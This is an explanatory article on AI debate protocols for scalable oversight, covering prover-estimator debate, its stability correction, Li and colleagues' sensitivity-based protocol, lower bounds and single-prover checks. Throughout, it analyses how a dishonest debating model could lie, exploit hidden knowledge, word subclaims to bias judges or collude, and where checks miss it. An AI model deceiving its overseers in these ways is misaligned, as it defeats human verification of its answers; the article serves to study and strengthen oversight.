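*Stability* rules this out. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can't overturn the main claim. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. The growth factor for the weights determines how stable Alice's argument needs to be. If the argument has to withstand errors of size ε, the factor must be at least 1/ε.

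In the discussion under the post, Irving listed two further requirements, that the argument be compact and that Alice know the right answers to the subclaims. Without the second requirement, she could make almost any argument stable by rewriting a computation as a polynomial and using the polynomial's values at a huge number of points as evidence. This would supply plenty of redundancy, but an Alice with limited computing power might be unable to calculate the values.

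### What a lying Alice can earn

Suppose Alice claims that a hard-to-factor number x is prime. Both debaters know it isn't, so Bob gives her claim a probability of zero and she gets no opening payment. As before, she claims that none of 1,000 intervals contains the smaller factor, which is equally likely to be in any of them.

Bob says that exactly one of these claims is false and gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. The random draw always makes one of them false, so the verdict on the main claim is always "false", which matches his estimate of zero. Alice gains nothing in this round. She then picks an interval, which we assume for brevity that the judge can check directly. If she says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.1 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 99.9 points in the other, so her average is zero. Her average is also zero if she says "too high". She would have earned 0.01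 points by admitting at the start that x is composite.

Bob only had to describe his uncertainty well enough that Alice couldn't improve on it, and he could do that without factoring x. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where they are.

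Soundness doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable. If the argument is unstable, she may be unable to earn much by telling the truth, but she still can't expect to profit from lying. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

### The correction of July 2026

In the 2025 form, Bob could make each estimate conditional on the labels drawn for earlier subclaims, and this conditional estimate went forward to the next round. A factoring debate with only two intervals shows how this can go wrong. Bob knows that one interval contains the smaller factor and thinks each is equally likely to contain it. If the draw labels the first interval free of factors, his conditional probability that the second is also free of factors must be zero.

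But the label came from a random draw unrelated to where the factor is. Alice can pick the second interval and say that zero is too low. Half the time the interval contains no factor and she wins the full weight of the round, and the other half she loses nothing. She profits from a lie even though neither debater knows the factor and Bob has described his uncertainty perfectly. If his overall estimate of 50% goes forward instead, her average gain is zero.

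That overall estimate is a *marginal* probability, the chance that a subclaim is true when nothing is assumed about the others. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version by defining stability in terms of marginal probabilities instead of conditional ones. Under the 2025 definition, an argument was stable if changing every conditional probability by less than ε changed the probability of the conclusion by less than a fixed fraction of ε.

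An argument has to meet a stricter standard to be stable under the marginal definition. If every conditional probability is within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier labels, then every marginal probability is too, but the reverse doesn't hold. In Bob's story about the 1,000 steps, for example, each step has a 99.9% marginal probability of being correct, but if the first 999 steps turn out to be correct, the conditional probability that the last one is correct is zero. A stable argument now has to withstand errors arranged in this way.

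### Making Bob out of Alice

The factoring example is easy for Bob because the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere. In general, Alice may know something about where the flaw is, and Bob's estimates have to reflect what she knows. The soundness proof shows that he can always make such estimates with limited extra computation, by using Alice's own strategy.

The procedure starts with a Bob who thinks every pattern of true and false subclaims is equally likely. With q subclaims, there are 2^q patterns. Each step searches for a test, based on Alice's strategy, that can tell patterns drawn from Bob's estimates from the true answers by more than some tolerance δ, on average over many questions. Any such test also shows which way Bob's estimates are wrong, so the procedure adjusts them slightly to reduce the error and repeats the search. This is a form of *online gradient descent*, a standard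 method for improving a guess step by step against an adversary. After at most a constant times 2^q/δ² adjustments, no such test remains.

Nobody could run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment depends on the true answers, which may take exponential time to find. But the resulting Bob is just a list of adjustments, and he can calculate each one by consulting Alice's strategy. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but he would have to be found through training.

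In the 2025 version, Bob produces his estimates in one round using a circuit with O(q · 2^(2q) · n · d²/η²) gates, each of which may consult Alice's strategy. A whole debate takes O(q · 2^(2q) · n · d³/η²) such consultations. Here n is the length of the question, d is the number of rounds, and η is the extra average payoff that Bob's imperfect estimates may allow Alice. An honest Alice earns only about 1/n on average, so η must be smaller than that, and for fixed q Bob's work then grows roughly as n³. The bound improves on writing out the full human-checkable argument only if that argument is longer than about n³.

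The factor of 2^(2q) is a much bigger problem in practice. If the human-checkable argument has length n⁴, the 2025 theorem sets q at about 4 × (8/ε)⁴, ignoring constant factors. Since ε is less than one half, q is more than 260,000 subclaims, and 2^(2q) has over 150,000 digits. The bound is still polynomial because q doesn't depend on n. A trained Bob might need far less computation, but nothing in the theorem implies this.

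The theorem gives a better result for the number of debates needed for training. An honest Alice's advantage of about 1/n should show up after roughly n debates. If Bob instead challenged subclaims at random, he might need as many debates as the full argument has steps. For n = 1,000 and an argument of n⁴ steps, that is roughly a thousand debates compared with a trillion.

### A guarantee about averages

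Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the result describes a game in which she moves first. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium* of this game, Alice commits to the strategy that does best once Bob has given his best reply. By the 2025 theorem, if Alice's arguments are nearly always stable and she can answer the subclaims, her error rate on the questions in any such equilibrium is below 4ε, or below 4% when ε is 1%.

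Li and colleagues point out that this is much weaker than the guarantees of earlier protocols, which gave each side one honest strategy that worked against every opponent. Estimates that work against one Alice can fail against another. If Alice learns during training that the factor is more often in the upper intervals, a Bob who treats all intervals alike will start to lose. Training therefore has to let Bob catch up, for instance by updating him several times for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to be less stable and harder than training towards a strategy that is best against every opponent.

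The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. For any given number x, some Alice happens to pick the interval containing its factor, and Bob's estimates will lose to her on that number. Such luck averages out over many random numbers, but a user who cares about one question can't be sure it isn't among the few per cent that Alice gets wrong. Li and colleagues' own protocol restores a guarantee for each question by having Bob choose the subclaims again and limiting how sensitive Alice's argument may be.

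### Where stable arguments come from

Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for every human judgement an argument needs. Their method goes back to von Neumann, who in 1956 studied how to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts by repeating each part several times and taking a majority vote.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and each is 99% certain. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps are right is about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose Alice can find five independent pieces of evidence for each step, each 99% reliable, and takes the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong, which has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. The chance that any of the 1,000 majorities is wrong is just under 1%. The conclusion is then as reliable as a single piece of evidence, so it can serve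 as a step in a larger argument.

To combine 1,000 such conclusions, Alice needs five versions of each, built from fresh evidence. A million-step argument then requires 25 independent pieces of evidence for every step, and each further level multiplies that number by five. Only a few of these pieces come up in the debate, but all of them have to exist.

The calculation depends on errors being nearly independent. This fits the 2025 conditional definition, which requires Bob's estimate for each piece of evidence to be close to the truth whatever the labels on the others. If only marginal errors are limited, he can say that three of the five pieces of evidence for a step fail together one time in 60, with every group of three equally likely. Each piece is then wrong only 1% of the time, but the majority is wrong 1.7% of the time. If he says the same about 60 of the 1,000 steps, and that exactly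 one of those 60 majorities fails each time, the conclusion is always false. Errors of this kind rarely make a single majority wrong, but they can defeat an argument that needs a long list of majorities to all be right.

The evidence may be correlated even if Bob's errors are independent. For example, three articles that support a claim could all rely on the same press release. Asking people about each article separately won't reveal this, because the judge also needs to know how the articles came to be written. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether human judges can tell when evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* points out that adding votes doesn't help if a shared blind spot makes them all fail together.

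### Whether this solves the original problem

Barnes, who had run into obfuscated arguments in the experiments at OpenAI, replied to the 2025 post. She was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate. She also found the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading.

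Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked why. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would see the result as significant, because it showed that such arguments threaten only completeness. He wondered if Barnes was worried that Bob's strategy, though small enough in theory, would be too inefficient in practice. Barnes answered that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In 2020, she and Christiano had wanted a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are equally long and fragile, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in their post.

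The payoffs support her claim. Bob can respond to a sound proof of 1,000 steps the same way as to an obfuscated one, by calling the conclusion false and giving each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. An honest Alice can pick any step and correctly say that the estimate is too low, whereas a liar only breaks even, but Bob's error is just 0.1 percentage points. If the chosen step splits into another 1,000 steps, Bob can spread that error over them and be off by only 0.0001 points on each. Weights that grow 100-fold at each level don't make up for this 1,000-fold drop, so after a few levels Alice's reward for honesty is negligible.

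A growth factor above 1,000 would fix this, but it would require a correspondingly tiny opening payment. The difference between an honest and a dishonest Alice would then be so small that training would need about as many debates as if Bob challenged steps at random. This is why the protocol excludes long chains of necessary steps. When a commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes gave the same reason in terms of the 2025 definition, which requires the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. This rules out any argument where errors can add up, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

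Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, the problem may seldom arise in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. Second, a protocol might be able to detect when debaters would know where to look for a flaw, as they would in a proof about primality tests but not among the intervals of the factoring debate. Debate could then support long, fragile arguments that the debaters understood well.

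Irving agreed with this assessment, and according to the post, the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. So the two sides differed mainly over how much had changed. Prover-estimator debate removes the reward for obfuscation without requiring the judge to distrust every long argument, since long arguments with enough redundancy can still win. But it excludes honest arguments that it can't distinguish from obfuscated ones, as Barnes described.

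Pfau suggested a way to find out how many arguments this might affect. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can present a different correct proof, so the honest one has to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau thought research advice often depends on this sort of taste, and he found it unclear what independent evidence for it would look like.

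Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if people tend to rate negatively worded claims as improbable and positively worded ones as probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can choose wordings that make people's judgements contradict each other. Bob then loses points for inconsistency if he predicts those judgements accurately, but if he keeps his estimates consistent, he loses when a human disagrees with him. Irving called systematic bias a big issue that other protocols might partly address.

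The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the factoring debate, an Alice who secretly knew the factor could pick its interval, say that 99.9% was too high, and win 99.9 points. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both debaters can use the same heuristics, as copies of one model or similar models could. He thought that if Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or the context she is working from, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. He said any protocol of this kind needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expected her to find arguments that she can navigate and Bob can't defend against.

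## Limiting how far a few wrong subclaims can change the conclusion

Prover-estimator debate requires Bob's estimates to suit the particular Alice he faces, and it gives guarantees only on average over many questions. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that avoids both problems and works for the same arguments. Instead of making estimates, Bob works out whether a few errors in Alice's subclaims would be enough to make her conclusion fail. If so, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one of her subclaims at random and the debate continues on that subclaim.

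If Alice can defend a false conclusion only by making many false subclaims, a random check has a fair chance of finding one, so Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Alice splits a claim into q subclaims and labels each one true or false. A rule both debaters accepted beforehand turns the labels into a verdict, for example "true if most of the subclaims are true". A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if switching all of their labels would change the verdict. In the dispute about the library version, Alice offered three pieces of evidence, needed at least two to support her, and said that all three did. Any two of the three form a sensitive block, and so do all three together.

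*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, is the solution to a *linear program*, a problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible under constraints that are also sums. As Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs (2018), in *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity*, set it out, each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B, and the task is to:

- make the total of all the w_B as large as possible,
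- keep every w_B at 0 or more,
- and, for each subclaim, keep the total weight of the blocks that contain it at 1 or less.

With the three pieces of evidence, the best choice is a weight of ½ on each of the three pairs. Every piece belongs to two pairs, so it carries a total weight of exactly 1, and ρ is 1.5. If the weights had to be whole numbers, the program would count sensitive blocks that don't overlap, and the answer would be 1 because any two of the pairs share a member. This count can be far below ρ. Ambainis and colleagues constructed rules for which ρ grows roughly as the count to the power of 1.5.

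Every linear program has a partner, its *dual*, and here the two have the same solution. The dual puts a weight u_i on each subclaim i instead of on each block, and the task is to:

- make the total of all the u_i as small as possible,
- keep every u_i at 0 or more,
- and, for each sensitive block, keep the total weight of its members at 1 or more.

In the example, each piece of evidence gets weight ½, and the total is again 1.5. In *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) describe the original program as packing in as many blocks as possible, and the dual as hitting every block with the least total weight.

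Bob can use the dual weights to choose which subclaim to check. If he picks subclaim i with probability u_i/ρ, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one in any given sensitive block, because the weights in the block add up to at least 1 and all the weights together add up to ρ. With three pieces of evidence, he picks one at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least two of the pieces fail to support it, so he has at least a two-thirds chance of picking one of those.

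### A survey of 99 papers

Li and colleagues' main example is the research agent that defends a statistical assumption by citing published papers. Suppose it cites 99 papers, each a subclaim, and at least 50 must be correct and support the assumption.

If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption, but most don't, then at least a sixth of all the papers must have false labels. Bob checks a random paper from the two thirds she counts in her favour. His chance of finding a false label is at least a quarter (one sixth divided by two thirds), so ρ is about 4. If there are 99 papers and Alice counts 66 in her favour, at least 17 of those labels must be false, which gives Bob at least a 26% chance. He doesn't check the other 33, because correcting errors there could only help Alice's case.

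| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest false labels that would overturn it | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.58 | 39% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

In the last row, one bad paper would overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. If the limit on ρ is 4, he can reject any argument that claims fewer than 66 papers. This excludes some true claims. If 55 papers support the assumption, Alice can't win by saying so. She also can't safely exaggerate the number to 66, because 11 of those labels would be false and Bob would pick one of them a sixth of the time.

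The weights matter more when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose the assumption also requires the agent's dataset to be genuine. The dual gives this subclaim a weight of 1 and each of the 66 papers 1/17, so ρ is 4.88. Bob then asks about the dataset in 20% of debates, compared with 1% if he chose among all 100 subclaims with equal probability. If Alice lies about the papers instead, his chance of picking a false label is also at least 20%. *How to Avoid Debate* uses a narrower condition that amounts to giving every answer the same weight. This argument would do badly under that condition because a single wrong answer can overturn the conclusion.

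For a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be correct, such as the factoring debate with 1,000 intervals, ρ is 1,000. Bob can reject Alice's argument in that debate without knowing anything about the factors, but he would also reject the same argument about a number that really was prime. If Alice instead says that a chain fails because step 412 is wrong, ρ is 1. Her conclusion can be false only if she is wrong about that step, so Bob always examines that step.

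### The same condition as stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each label is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are arranged. They prove that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

To prove the bound, we start with any random pattern of errors in which each label is wrong with probability at most ε. Dividing the probability of each sensitive block by ε gives weights that satisfy the constraints on w_B, so their total is at most ρ, and the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The weights with the largest total also describe the worst pattern of errors. With 66 favourable papers, this pattern makes a random group of 17 wrong together. If this happens 10% of the time, each paper is wrong only 2.6% of the time, but the conclusion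 is wrong 10% of the time, which is 3.88 times as often.

The new protocol therefore does not answer Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate, since an honest argument that needs every step to be right still can't win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might require debaters to give machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and to debate only the subclaims that depend on accumulated evidence.

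### One round of the debate

Alice begins by answering the main question yes or no. Each of the d rounds then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and labels them. If the rule doesn't turn her labels into the answer that she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her labels. If ρ is above the agreed limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights u_i. Alice now has to defend her label for that subclaim.

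After the last round, a human answers the remaining question. Alice wins if the human agrees with her label, and Bob wins otherwise.

All of this depends on a sound rule. Suppose Alice picked 99 favourable papers out of thousands. Every label could be correct and the conclusion still false, so Bob would have no wrong label to find. Li and colleagues therefore let the rule reject a proposed split. Whenever it accepts one, correct labels must lead to the correct answer, and humans must be able to verify this easily. In the survey, the rule would have to settle which papers count before Alice chose any.

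Bob's calculation can also be hard. The 66 favourable papers contain more than 10¹⁵ groups of 17, and the dual program has one constraint for each group. Because a majority vote treats all papers alike, Bob can divide 66 by 17 instead of solving the program. A complicated rule with many subclaims might have no such shortcut, which is one reason Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple.

### Why a false answer gets caught

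Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer to the main question, and her first split passes both checks. The rule then produces her wrong answer from her labels, but it would produce the right answer from the correct labels. So at least one of her labels is false, and correcting all the false ones would change the answer, which means her false labels form a sensitive block.

The dual's constraints require the members of this block to have a total weight of at least 1, and the total for all the subclaims is at most ρ, where ρ now stands for the agreed limit. Bob therefore picks a false label with probability at least 1/ρ, in which case Alice enters the next round defending a false answer. The same reasoning applies in each round, so after d rounds, the chance that she is still defending a false answer or has already lost by failing a check is at least 1/ρᵈ. If she is still defending a false answer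 at the end, the human disagrees with her and she loses.

It makes no difference how clever Alice is, because Bob draws at random after she has committed herself to the labels.

An honest Alice always wins if she can split every claim that comes up into subclaims she can answer, with ρ within the limit. So the judge can have the debaters play many times and reject Alice's answer if she loses even once. After ρᵈ debates, a false answer survives with probability at most about 37%, and each further ρᵈ debates multiply that bound by about 0.37. With O(ρᵈ log n) debates, the chance of missing a false answer falls below any chosen power of 1/n, where n is the length of the question.

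### What the repetitions cost

With a limit of ρ = 4, a depth of five rounds and 99 subclaims per split, the full tree of claims has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final questions, while ρᵈ is 1,024. Catching a false answer 99% of the time takes about 4,700 debates, each with one human question. Alice labels 495 subclaims per debate, or about 2.3 million in all, roughly 4,000 times fewer than she would label if she wrote out the whole tree.

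The new protocol requires more human questions than the 2023 protocol but far less work from the debaters. The 2023 protocol would need only one human question, but it would also need all 9.5 billion endpoints.

The gap between ρᵈ and the size of the full tree grows with the number of rounds. With log₂ n rounds, the full tree has about n^6.6 final questions, while ρᵈ is n². For a question of 1,000 bits, which takes ten rounds, the full tree has about 9 × 10¹⁹ final questions and ρᵈ is about a million. Stronger evidence reduces ρᵈ further. If all 99 papers agree at every level, ρ is 1.98, and ρᵈ is only about 30 for five rounds. Raising the limit on ρ from 4 to 10 would allow weaker arguments, letting Alice win with 55 papers, but it would increase ρᵈ for five rounds from 1,024 to 100,000.

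An argument with no redundancy gains nothing from this limit. When the debaters repeatedly halve a computation of T steps, each claim is true only if both halves are correct, so ρ is 2. The debate has d = log₂ T rounds, so ρᵈ = T, and Bob does no better than picking a step at random.

The theorem also assumes that Alice answers every subclaim correctly. If she correctly predicts 99% of the human's final answers, she loses about 1% of debates even when her main claim is true. The theorem only guarantees that a false answer loses at least about 0.1% of the time, which is a tenth of that rate. Her conclusion could survive a few mislabelled papers, since it takes 17 to overturn it, but a rule that rejects her after one loss could still reject her over a single mislabelled paper. A judge who allowed for occasional mistakes would have to know how often an honest Alice makes them, and would need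 many more debates to detect the small difference in loss rates between true and false answers.

### What changes from prover-estimator debate

The new guarantee holds for each question separately, because it comes from Bob's random draws and not from averaging over many questions. A false answer to any question has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of losing each debate, so a user can repeat the debate on one question until the risk of accepting a false answer is small enough.

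Bob's strategy also no longer depends on Alice's, so he needs her labels and the rule but not a model of how she tends to cheat. This deals with the case Gurkenglas raised, because the guarantee holds even if Alice knows far more than Bob or has unlimited computing power.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, unlike Bob's replies in a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is exactly true for Alice, because honesty always wins if she has a suitable argument, but it is true for Bob only with enough repetition. In a single debate, a Bob who knew which paper was bad could do better by choosing it than by drawing at random. After enough repetitions, though, drawing at random catches almost every false answer, so the extra knowledge could gain him very little.

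The new Bob can also need far less computation. In the July 2026 version of prover-estimator debate, the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is more than 10⁸⁹ for q = 99 subclaims. But training still needs about as many debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that prover-estimator debate gives a useful signal after about ρᵈ debates, and the new protocol first catches a careful liar after about the same number.

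### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol of this kind needs about ρᵈ questions. They treat Bob and the judge as a single honest checker, who sees the whole tree of subclaims and can exchange any messages with Alice but can't assume she is honest. If ρ is the sensitivity at every split, a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human questions. For ρ = 4, five rounds and an error of 1%, the minimum is 1,004, so the roughly 4,700 debates above are less than five times the minimum.

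The survey shows the idea behind the proof. Alice's 66 favourable labels might all be correct, or a random 17 of them might be false. Her conclusion is true in the first case and false in the second, but she can say exactly the same things in both. The checker can tell the cases apart only by asking about one of the 17 false labels. In the second case, each of the 66 papers has a 17 in 66 chance of being mislabelled, so a checker who asks m questions notices a difference with probability at most m × 17/66, or m/ρ.

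For rules other than a majority vote, the weights w_B determine how likely each block of errors is in the second world. The same construction repeats down the tree. Making a label false takes errors in only one sensitive block of the subclaims beneath it, and that block is again chosen at random. After d levels, the answer to each final question differs between the two worlds with probability at most 1/ρᵈ, so the checker sees a difference with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If the checker is right with probability 1 − ε in both worlds, its probability of accepting Alice's conclusion must be at least 1 − 2ε higher in the first world than in the second, so m must be at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

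Complexity theorists had most of these ideas before anyone applied them to debate. Aaronson, in *Quantum Certificate Complexity*, studied how many randomly chosen bits a checker has to read to test a claimed input. Kulkarni and Tal recount in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2013) that this number equals fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor, and that the sensitivity of a rule built out of other rules is at most the product of theirs. In suitable cases it equals the product, which is where the exponent d in ρᵈ comes from. Aaronson also mentions an observation by Raz and colleagues that extra rounds with a prover, however many, don't reduce the number of bits the checker has to read. Likewise, Bob can't get below ρᵈ by asking Alice more questions.

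The count includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so the result doesn't conflict with *Debate is efficient with your time*. There, the judge reads only O(log n) bits because an all-knowing Bob points to the error, and Bob's work isn't counted.

### Two assumptions and two ways forward

The lower bound assumes that all the final questions are different. If a claim rests on 99 subclaims that are the same question in different words, one human answer settles them all. The bound also applies only to a particular tree of subclaims, so Alice may be able to find a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion.

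The other assumption is that human judgement is a black box, so the checker can learn the answer to a question only by asking it. The answers in the proof's second world can then differ on any set of questions while all the other answers stay the same. A checker can do much better when the questions have a known structure. In factoring, for example, a primality test determines whether a number has a nontrivial factor without asking about each possible factor separately.

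Li and colleagues leave open two ways past the barrier. One is to make better use of Bob, who may be able to solve the same problems as Alice, though the protocol only requires him to understand the structure of her argument. The other is to exploit the limits of a real Alice, which might help because the lower bound assumes an Alice who can use any strategy, however much computation it takes. Brown-Cohen and Irving tried this with planted questions, which Bob can answer but a bluffing Alice can't.

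The other way is to stop treating human judgement as a black box. In classical results on interactive proofs, a checker who can work with the code of a computation can verify much more than one who can only query it. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about how human answers relate to each other would be enough.

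## Human judgement as a black box, and checking one AI without an opponent

Li and colleagues' lower bound and the case for having two debaters both depend on treating human judgement as a black box. If the judge can see every detail of a computation, one untrusted AI can convince the judge of as much as two debaters can. Alice answers questions alone, and the judge's random choices replace Bob. This method fails when the computation includes questions that only a person can answer.

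### How a judge can check Alice alone

In an *interactive proof*, a fast judge questions a single party, the *prover*, who may lie and may have unlimited computing power. In 1990, Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, as a small example shows.

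Suppose Alice claims that the formula "x or y" is true for all four ways of setting x and y to true or false. It is actually true for three.

1. The judge writes true as 1 and false as 0, and replaces the formula with x + y − xy, which gives 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Alice is now claiming that the four values add up to 4.
2. The judge asks her to add up the values over y only and leave x as a variable. The correct answer is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. Alice needs 4, so she sends a different line, such as 2x + 1.
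3. The judge picks a random number for x, say 7. Alice's line gives 15, but the correct one gives 8. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so she would need great luck to be right here.
4. Alice now has to defend 15 as the total over y when x is 7. The correct expression is 7 − 6y, which gives a total of 8, so she lies again and sends 7 + y.
5. The judge picks a random number for y, say 5. Alice's line gives 12. The judge works out x + y − xy directly, gets −23, and rejects her claim.

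If the judge does the arithmetic modulo a prime near a billion and picks numbers from that whole range, Alice's chance of escaping detection is about two in a billion. With 100 variables, the judge needs about 100 rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ checks. The full proof for PSPACE adds steps that keep the expressions from becoming too complicated.

In the last step, the judge evaluates the formula at x = 7 and y = 5, which are neither true nor false. This works for any algebraic expression, but not for human judgement. Suppose the formula includes a person's judgement of whether a study has a clear flaw, and x and y are two bits of the study's text. The person can't judge the study when x is 7, because a bit of text can only be 0 or 1.

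The *PCP theorem* relies on similar algebra. It states that anyone can rewrite a proof of a yes answer to an NP problem so that a checker has to read only a few randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is.

### What survives with a black box

A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when every party may consult the same arbitrary black box, and IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Suppose the black box is a person's judgement, and Alice claims that the person would reject every possible 100-bit message. Alice can say exactly the same things to the judge whether the person would reject them all or would accept one chosen at random. If the judge asks about a million messages, the chance of hitting the exception is about one in 10²⁴, so the judge will accept the false claim as readily as the true one. In a debate, Bob can refute the false claim by naming the message the person would accept.

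Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that for almost all oracles, IP differs from PSPACE and interactive proofs do not cover co-NP, the class of problems where every no answer has a witness that is easy to check. The claim about messages is of this kind, since one acceptable message would refute it. The PCP theorem can also fail when an oracle is present. According to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Fortnow constructed an oracle for which some NP problems have no proof that a judge can check by reading a fixed power of n bits.

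Debate still reaches all of PSPACE with any oracle, as long as the judge can read the whole transcript, as Russell and Sundaram (1993) noted in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*. They also found that if the judge can read only nᵏ bits, for some fixed k, then with a random oracle no such debate can settle certain problems even in NP. Their hard problem concerns strings of n²ᵏ bits, so the judge can't read even one question to the oracle in full. The 2023 protocol allows for this by counting the length of a question in the judge's time. But the debates that Condon and others constructed in the 1990s, in which the judge reads only a constant number of bits, don't carry over to human judgement.

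Irving argues that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise, meaning hold for every black box, to matter for AI safety. Nobody can write out a person's reasoning as a circuit, or extend the person's answers to the extra numbers the algebra needs. A theorem that fails for some black boxes can apply to people only if it uses some fact about how people answer, and nobody knows of a suitable fact.

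He calls this a heuristic and expects exceptions, which would be welcome because methods that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule applies only when the judge is something like a human. If an ordinary program can check the answers, developers can use the algebraic methods, for example to train models that prove their own answers correct. A result that relativises can still be useless in practice, since an oracle shared by everyone represents the limits of human intuition but not of the AI's knowledge.

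### The objection to relying on an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. The assumption of truthfulness worries them most. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues add that this assumption amounts to giving the judge a powerful ally, even though oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any model.

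Supporters of debate can reply that the game is meant to make truth the winning strategy. The theorems show that Bob has a strategy for exposing false claims, and training rewards him for using it whether or not he values honesty. This reply assumes that training finds the strategy, which could fail to happen if Bob is too weak to find the flaw, if the two models collude, or if training stops too early. Equal ability matters less than the objection suggests, at least for some protocols. The 2023 protocol and Li and colleagues' protocol work against an Alice with unlimited computing power, as long as Bob can do his own part. Prover-estimator debate, however, needs Bob to know roughly what Alice knows.

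A protocol with a single prover avoids these questions about Bob. The judge rejects false claims regardless of how Alice was trained. The judge still needs her cooperation to get a useful answer, but if she doesn't cooperate, the judge gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

### Why this can't work for every computation

Barbara and colleagues proved that no single-prover protocol lets the judge ask fewer questions on every computation that consults an oracle. The reason is similar to the one for the 100-bit messages. Suppose a person would reject one random clause of the 1,000-clause contract, which passes only if every clause is acceptable. Alice can act as if the person accepted it, and a judge who asks the person about 100 clauses catches her only 10% of the time.

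In general, if a computation asks t questions and its result can depend on any one of the answers, the number of questions the judge asks must grow in proportion to t. More rounds of conversation don't reduce this number. Neither does limiting Alice's computing power, because this way of lying takes her no more work than honesty. If she also has to find a solution, the total length of her messages must grow in proportion to t, even if the judge can ask more than t questions.

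Without a Bob to name the bad clause, the judge needs some other advantage.

### Robust computations and random checks

*How to Avoid Debate* limits the kind of computation. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer changes which questions the program asks later, the answers to those new questions still count as correct if they are right for the questions asked. Robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which every answer has equal weight.

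In the survey of 99 papers, the statistical assumption holds if at least 50 papers support it. If only 33 do, Alice has to misreport at least 17 papers to claim that it holds. The survey can therefore tolerate 16 errors, so ε is about 16%. If the judge checks 13 of her answers at random, the chance of finding none of the false ones is less than 9%. Thirteen checks would still be enough for 99 million papers in the same proportions.

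Robustness depends on the true answers, which the judge doesn't know. If 49 papers support the assumption, Alice needs only one false answer to change the result, and 13 checks will probably miss it. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob uses Alice's own labels to work out how sensitive the argument is, and can reject it. Without an opponent, the judge has to know beforehand that the computation is robust.

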